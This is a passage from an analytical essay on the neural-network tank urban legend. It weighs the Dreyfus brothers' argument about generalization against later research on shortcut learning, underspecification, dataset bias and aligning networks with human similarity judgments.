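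In an appendix, the contractor complained that companies across the field seemed to have chosen test photographs to suit the peculiarities of their own devices, "since good results promote any program". It proposed a shared library of film showing each kind of target in different seasons and surroundings, at different scales and in different film qualities. Such a library would have greatly reduced confounds like the one in the tank story. The contractor didn't mention a network that had confused tanks with the weather, though such a case would have helped its argument. This is slight evidence that it hadn't heard of one by 1966, but it may have left hearsay out of a report to a government sponsor.

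### How much remains unknown

None of these documents describes a machine that failed because of the lighting, but they weaken one of Gwern's arguments for tracing the story to Philco. Gwern considers the objection that the Army may have had many neural network projects, any of which could be the real origin, and replies that other projects should have left spin-offs or declassified reports. Tanks also don't seem to have been a major focus of early research, since Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of neural networks never mentions them.

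The 1966 report is the kind of trace that Gwern expected another project to leave. Gwern may still be right about the focus of the research, because tanks were only one of ten kinds of target in that programme, along with dams, bridges, railways and others, and most of the pictures weren't of military targets. But several teams could still have worked on a minor subject. The contractor mentions several organizations working on target recognition, and much of what they wrote went to military sponsors, so a historian of neural networks might never come across it.

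Philco's classified final reports could show whether anyone tested its classifier on new photographs. For the other projects, the censors' deletions make it hard even to work out whom to ask. If a demonstration did fail in front of the Army, the contractor would have had little reason to write it up.

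## Whether the Dreyfuses' argument holds without the story

The brothers published their argument in 1988 without the tanks, so it doesn't depend on whether an army project ever failed. The argument goes from a fact about examples to a claim about brains, and there is a large gap in reasoning between the two.

### The argument, step by step

Dreyfus and Dreyfus start from the fact that a finite set of examples fits many rules. They mention intelligence-test questions that ask people to continue a sequence. After 1, 2, 4, for instance, the next number could be 8 if each number is double the last, or 7 if the steps grow by one. Such questions work only because most people share a sense of which answer is simple and reasonable.

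A network has the same problem. Suppose four yes-or-no features describe each photograph: whether it shows a tank, whether the day is sunny, whether it is morning and whether a road is visible. That makes 2⁴ = 16 kinds of picture. A rule assigns "tank" or "no tank" to each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. If the training pictures cover ten of the sixteen kinds, 2⁶ = 64 rules fit all of them. For any kind not in the training pictures, 32 of those rules assign "tank" and the other 32 assign "no tank". The examples alone therefore can't settle the brothers' question, "What counts as the same type?"

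An unexpected answer may therefore just follow a different definition of the type, and Dreyfus (1992) even calls detecting shadows "just as legitimate as detecting tanks". But he doesn't think this makes such a network useful. People see symmetrical objects as similar, he thinks, because of the bodies they have. They would call a system stupid if it treated mirror images as different but grouped things together because they had some red on them.

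Designers try to avoid this by narrowing the hypothesis space. In the example above, they could allow only single-feature rules. That leaves eight rules, two for each feature, because the network can answer "tank" when the feature is present or when it is absent. The brothers accept that only one rule in the space will fit after enough examples. They concede too much, because the tank rule and the sun rule both fit every picture in the army's collection.

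The Dreyfuses themselves object that the designer of a restricted network has decided in advance which generalizations it can never find. They think this is fine for toy problems, but that in real situations people generalize in whatever way suits the context. A restricted network shows the intelligence its designer built in for one context and lacks the common sense to adapt to another.

The brothers drew three different conclusions from this. In 1988 they wrote that "perhaps" a network must share the size, architecture and initial connections of the human brain to generalize as people do. They added that to learn humanlike associations from its own experience, it would also require human needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that can be injured. In the 1992 paper, they dropped the "perhaps" and added socialization to the list. In the 1992 book, the requirement is instead a network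 that shares "our commonsense understanding of the world", and the sentence about the brain reappears two pages later with "perhaps" still in it. The strongest version therefore appears only in the 1992 paper, where it directly follows the tank story and has no other new support.

### Rules first, then experience

The 1992 paper also proposes a remedy. Dreyfus and Dreyfus noticed that experts tend to agree about a new situation even though each has learned from different cases. Networks that start as blank slates are not guaranteed to agree, because even tens of thousands of examples don't determine all their connection strengths.

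The brothers' explanation is that experts start with similar lessons. A chess beginner learns rules about controlling the centre and counting material. With practice the player begins to notice things like a weakness on the king's side, and eventually, as an expert, just sees the right move. By then nobody could find the beginner's rules in the expert's brain, but the early lessons gave all the learners similar connections, which experience then modified. A network might therefore generalize more predictably if it first learned a beginner's concepts and only then trained on many cases.

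The Dreyfuses thought the practical problems were "immense". Nobody knew how neurons support a beginner's conscious reasoning, and a concept like weakness on the king's side may have no definition that a programmer could write down. They hoped at most for expertise in isolated domains such as chess, where human needs and social behaviour matter little.

This fits badly with the moral they drew from the tank story a few pages earlier. If a network could master chess without human socialization, it isn't clear why it would need socialization to find a tank. For the army, the remedy might have meant teaching the network about turrets and gun barrels before showing it pictures of the woods. That would have made the tank rule easier to learn, but a rule based on shadows would still have fitted every training picture.

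### What a single failure can prove

Even if the army project happened exactly as the brothers told it, it would show that a network can use an unintended feature, but not that a network has to resemble a brain to avoid doing so. The researchers could have photographed both the tanks and the empty woods in both kinds of weather. Classifying the pictures by weather would then have got half the training set wrong, and the learning rule would have kept adjusting the weights. The perceptron might still have failed to find tanks, but it would not have passed its tests by detecting sunshine.

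Having a brain doesn't prevent the mistake either. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* includes the Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War among its real cases. Their trainers used Soviet tanks, and the dogs then sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones, apparently because they had learned to recognize the fuel. The dogs had needs, emotions and vulnerable bodies, though the brothers could answer that dogs aren't human.

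They could better answer the suggestion about the weather by saying that somebody has to think of the weather. Photographs also differ in time of day, film, season and countless other ways, and it takes human common sense to know which of these might matter. The brothers never say this about the tanks. It is an inference from their 1988 remarks about designers who build in the intelligence, though Dreyfus comes close to it in the 1992 book, where he writes that whoever decides which cases are good examples is really "furnishing the intelligence".

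This is a good point about where the common sense comes from, but it doesn't support the claim about brains. If people can supply common sense through their choice of photographs, the network doesn't need a humanlike brain to supply it.

People also need less foresight than the reply suggests. Photographing the insects in random order, as Dietterich advises, would have dealt with the bubbles even if nobody had thought of them. Suppose the army plans 50 pictures with tanks and 50 without, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to take it on the sunny day or the cloudy one. The sunny share of each group will be about a half, with a standard deviation of

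√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07.

The difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it will be less than 0.2 about 95% of the time. A rule based on the sun scores 50% plus half that difference, which is usually no more than 60%. The same calculation applies to the roll of film and anything else that changed between the two days. It doesn't apply to things that the tanks bring with them, such as churned mud, which somebody would still have to think of.

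### Whether a modern network would make the mistake

Gwern considers it highly unlikely that a modern image network would fail in exactly this way. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* explains that programmers often standardize the brightness of pictures before training. They also train on copies that they have cropped, flipped, tinted, brightened or darkened, with the labels unchanged, which makes overall brightness a poor guide to the answer. The usual designs favour edges and shapes over averages. Most networks are also pretrained on a large, varied collection such as ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in a thousand categories, and a single shortcut that works for many of those categories at once is hard to find.

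The Dreyfuses' reply applies to much of this too. Programmers brighten and darken the copies because they already know that a cat in dim light is still a cat, and people chose the pretraining categories. Gwern's case is also strongest against a network that measures total light. The network in the brothers' version used shadows, which brightening a picture doesn't remove.

Pretraining did not prevent a similar mistake in a 2017 competition to identify fish in photographs taken on boats. According to Gidi Shperber's account, which Gwern cites, a pretrained network solved the problem almost immediately but then failed on the competition's separate test pictures. The kind of fish could be predicted from the boat.

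The tank story prompted Henderson and Rothe (2017), in *Picasso*, to build a tool for checking which parts of a picture a network relies on. They gave VGG16, an already trained image network, a photograph of a First World War tank and covered one part at a time. The network still labelled the picture "tank" when they covered parts of the sky, but its confidence was far lower when they covered parts of the treads. A network that measured total light would not be expected to respond to the treads in particular. But the demonstration used one photograph, and nobody had trained VGG16 on a collection in which tanks appeared only in one kind of weather. The tool could have helped the army's researchers find the fault, but the demonstration doesn't show that a modern network would have avoided it.

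### Networks that agree until conditions change

In the 1992 paper, Dreyfus and Dreyfus warned that networks could agree on all their training cases and still differ "completely" on new inputs, depending on details such as their initial connections. They concluded that there was little reason to trust any particular network on a new case.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested something close to this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting connection strengths and other chance elements of training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard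 deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones.

Pairs of copies gave different answers for 50.9% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions, and for 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures in the same categories. They disagreed on only 16.0% of all the ImageNet pictures, but using that figure exaggerates the effect because ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's categories. The copies also got only about 26% of ObjectNet right, which adds to the disagreement because two copies that are both wrong can still give different answers.

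"Completely" is therefore too strong. The copies hardly diverged under the change most like the one in the tank story. When the team made the pictures much brighter, the average fell to 60.7%, but the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

The problem also affects medical images. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The versions varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. A clinic with that camera could not have used the standard scores to choose among them.

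These results support the brothers' view that initial connections matter, but they don't suggest that the connections must match those of a human brain. The team advises testing networks directly for the behaviour people need from them, and developing training methods that favour it. Developing such methods is much like narrowing the hypothesis space, which the brothers had criticized as putting the designer's intelligence into the network.

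### Features that researchers overlook

Gwern relies heavily on large, varied collections of pictures, but even these differ in ways that networks can detect. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three such collections, all drawn from the internet, an image came from. With a million training images from each, it got 84.7% of the held-out images right, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a check, Liu and He trained the network on three sets drawn at random from a single collection, and it did no better than guessing on held-out images.

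Training on altered copies, one of Gwern's safeguards, raised the network's accuracy on this task from 76.8% to 84.7%. The alterations made it harder to memorize individual images but left the differences between the collections in place.

Liu and He suspected that the network might be using some trivial trace of how the images were processed. When they changed the colours, added noise or blurred the images in both the training and test sets, the accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. They concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces.

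They had overlooked the original size of the images, according to Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. Typical sizes differ between the collections, and resizing every image to the same dimensions leaves faint traces of the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on the same task and then gave them 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 by 100 pixels. The networks assigned 75–83% of the textures to DataComp, one of the collections, where that size is common.

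In another test, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each real image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference between the result and the original. Networks trained on these differences scored 88–89%, higher than networks trained on the images themselves, so the traces alone were enough for a high score. When they instead sorted the images into three groups by content, without using the collection labels, the groups matched the collections only 46.95% of the time. This may understate how much the collections differ in content, since the most obvious groupings by content need not match the collections.

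This is good evidence for the Dreyfuses' reply. Liu and He were looking for unintended features and varied the ones they thought of, but they still missed an important one.

Tests of current models can have a similar flaw. In *MMGist* (2026), five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered questions about images without seeing the images. They reached 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, because the answer could often be worked out from the wording or from general knowledge. A good score on AI2D therefore can't show that models use the diagrams, though they may well do so when they have them.

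*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reports tests of 194 models that connect pictures with text, from 16 families, to see how far each relied on features such as the background or objects that often appear together. The size and curation of the training data were the more reliable predictors of how well a model resisted such features. The study compared existing models, so other differences between them may have contributed, but it suggests that choosing better pictures helps.

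### Teaching networks what people find similar

The brothers' underlying claim is that a network must share people's sense of similarity to generalize as people do. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tried to teach networks that sense directly. They started with existing data in which people had picked the odd one out of three pictures. They adjusted one large network to imitate these choices, used it to produce many more judgments about ImageNet pictures, and trained other networks on those judgments.

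They then collected new human judgments. When the three pictures showed broadly different kinds of thing, the original networks' choices matched the majority's 36–57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After the extra training, they matched 66–69% of the time. People agreed with one another about 62% of the time, which is lower than the retrained networks' score because an individual's choice is harder to predict than the majority's.

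Before the extra training, one network treated lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards it placed lizards closer to other animals. This is the same kind of mistake as confusing tanks with sunshine, and correcting it seems to have helped the networks generalize. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested four networks on ten collections, with a single labelled example of each category, and 32 of the 40 results improved. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

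So the brothers were probably right that a humanlike sense of similarity helps a network generalize. But these networks acquired more of it from records of people's choices, without a human brain's architecture, a body or an upbringing. The brothers could correctly object that the intelligence still came from people. But in their own account of expertise, human beginners also get their first concepts from teachers, and the brothers wanted networks to start in a similar way. Context is a harder problem. The brothers wanted a network that could change what it counts as similar when the situation called for it, and the odd-one-out tests did not measure that.
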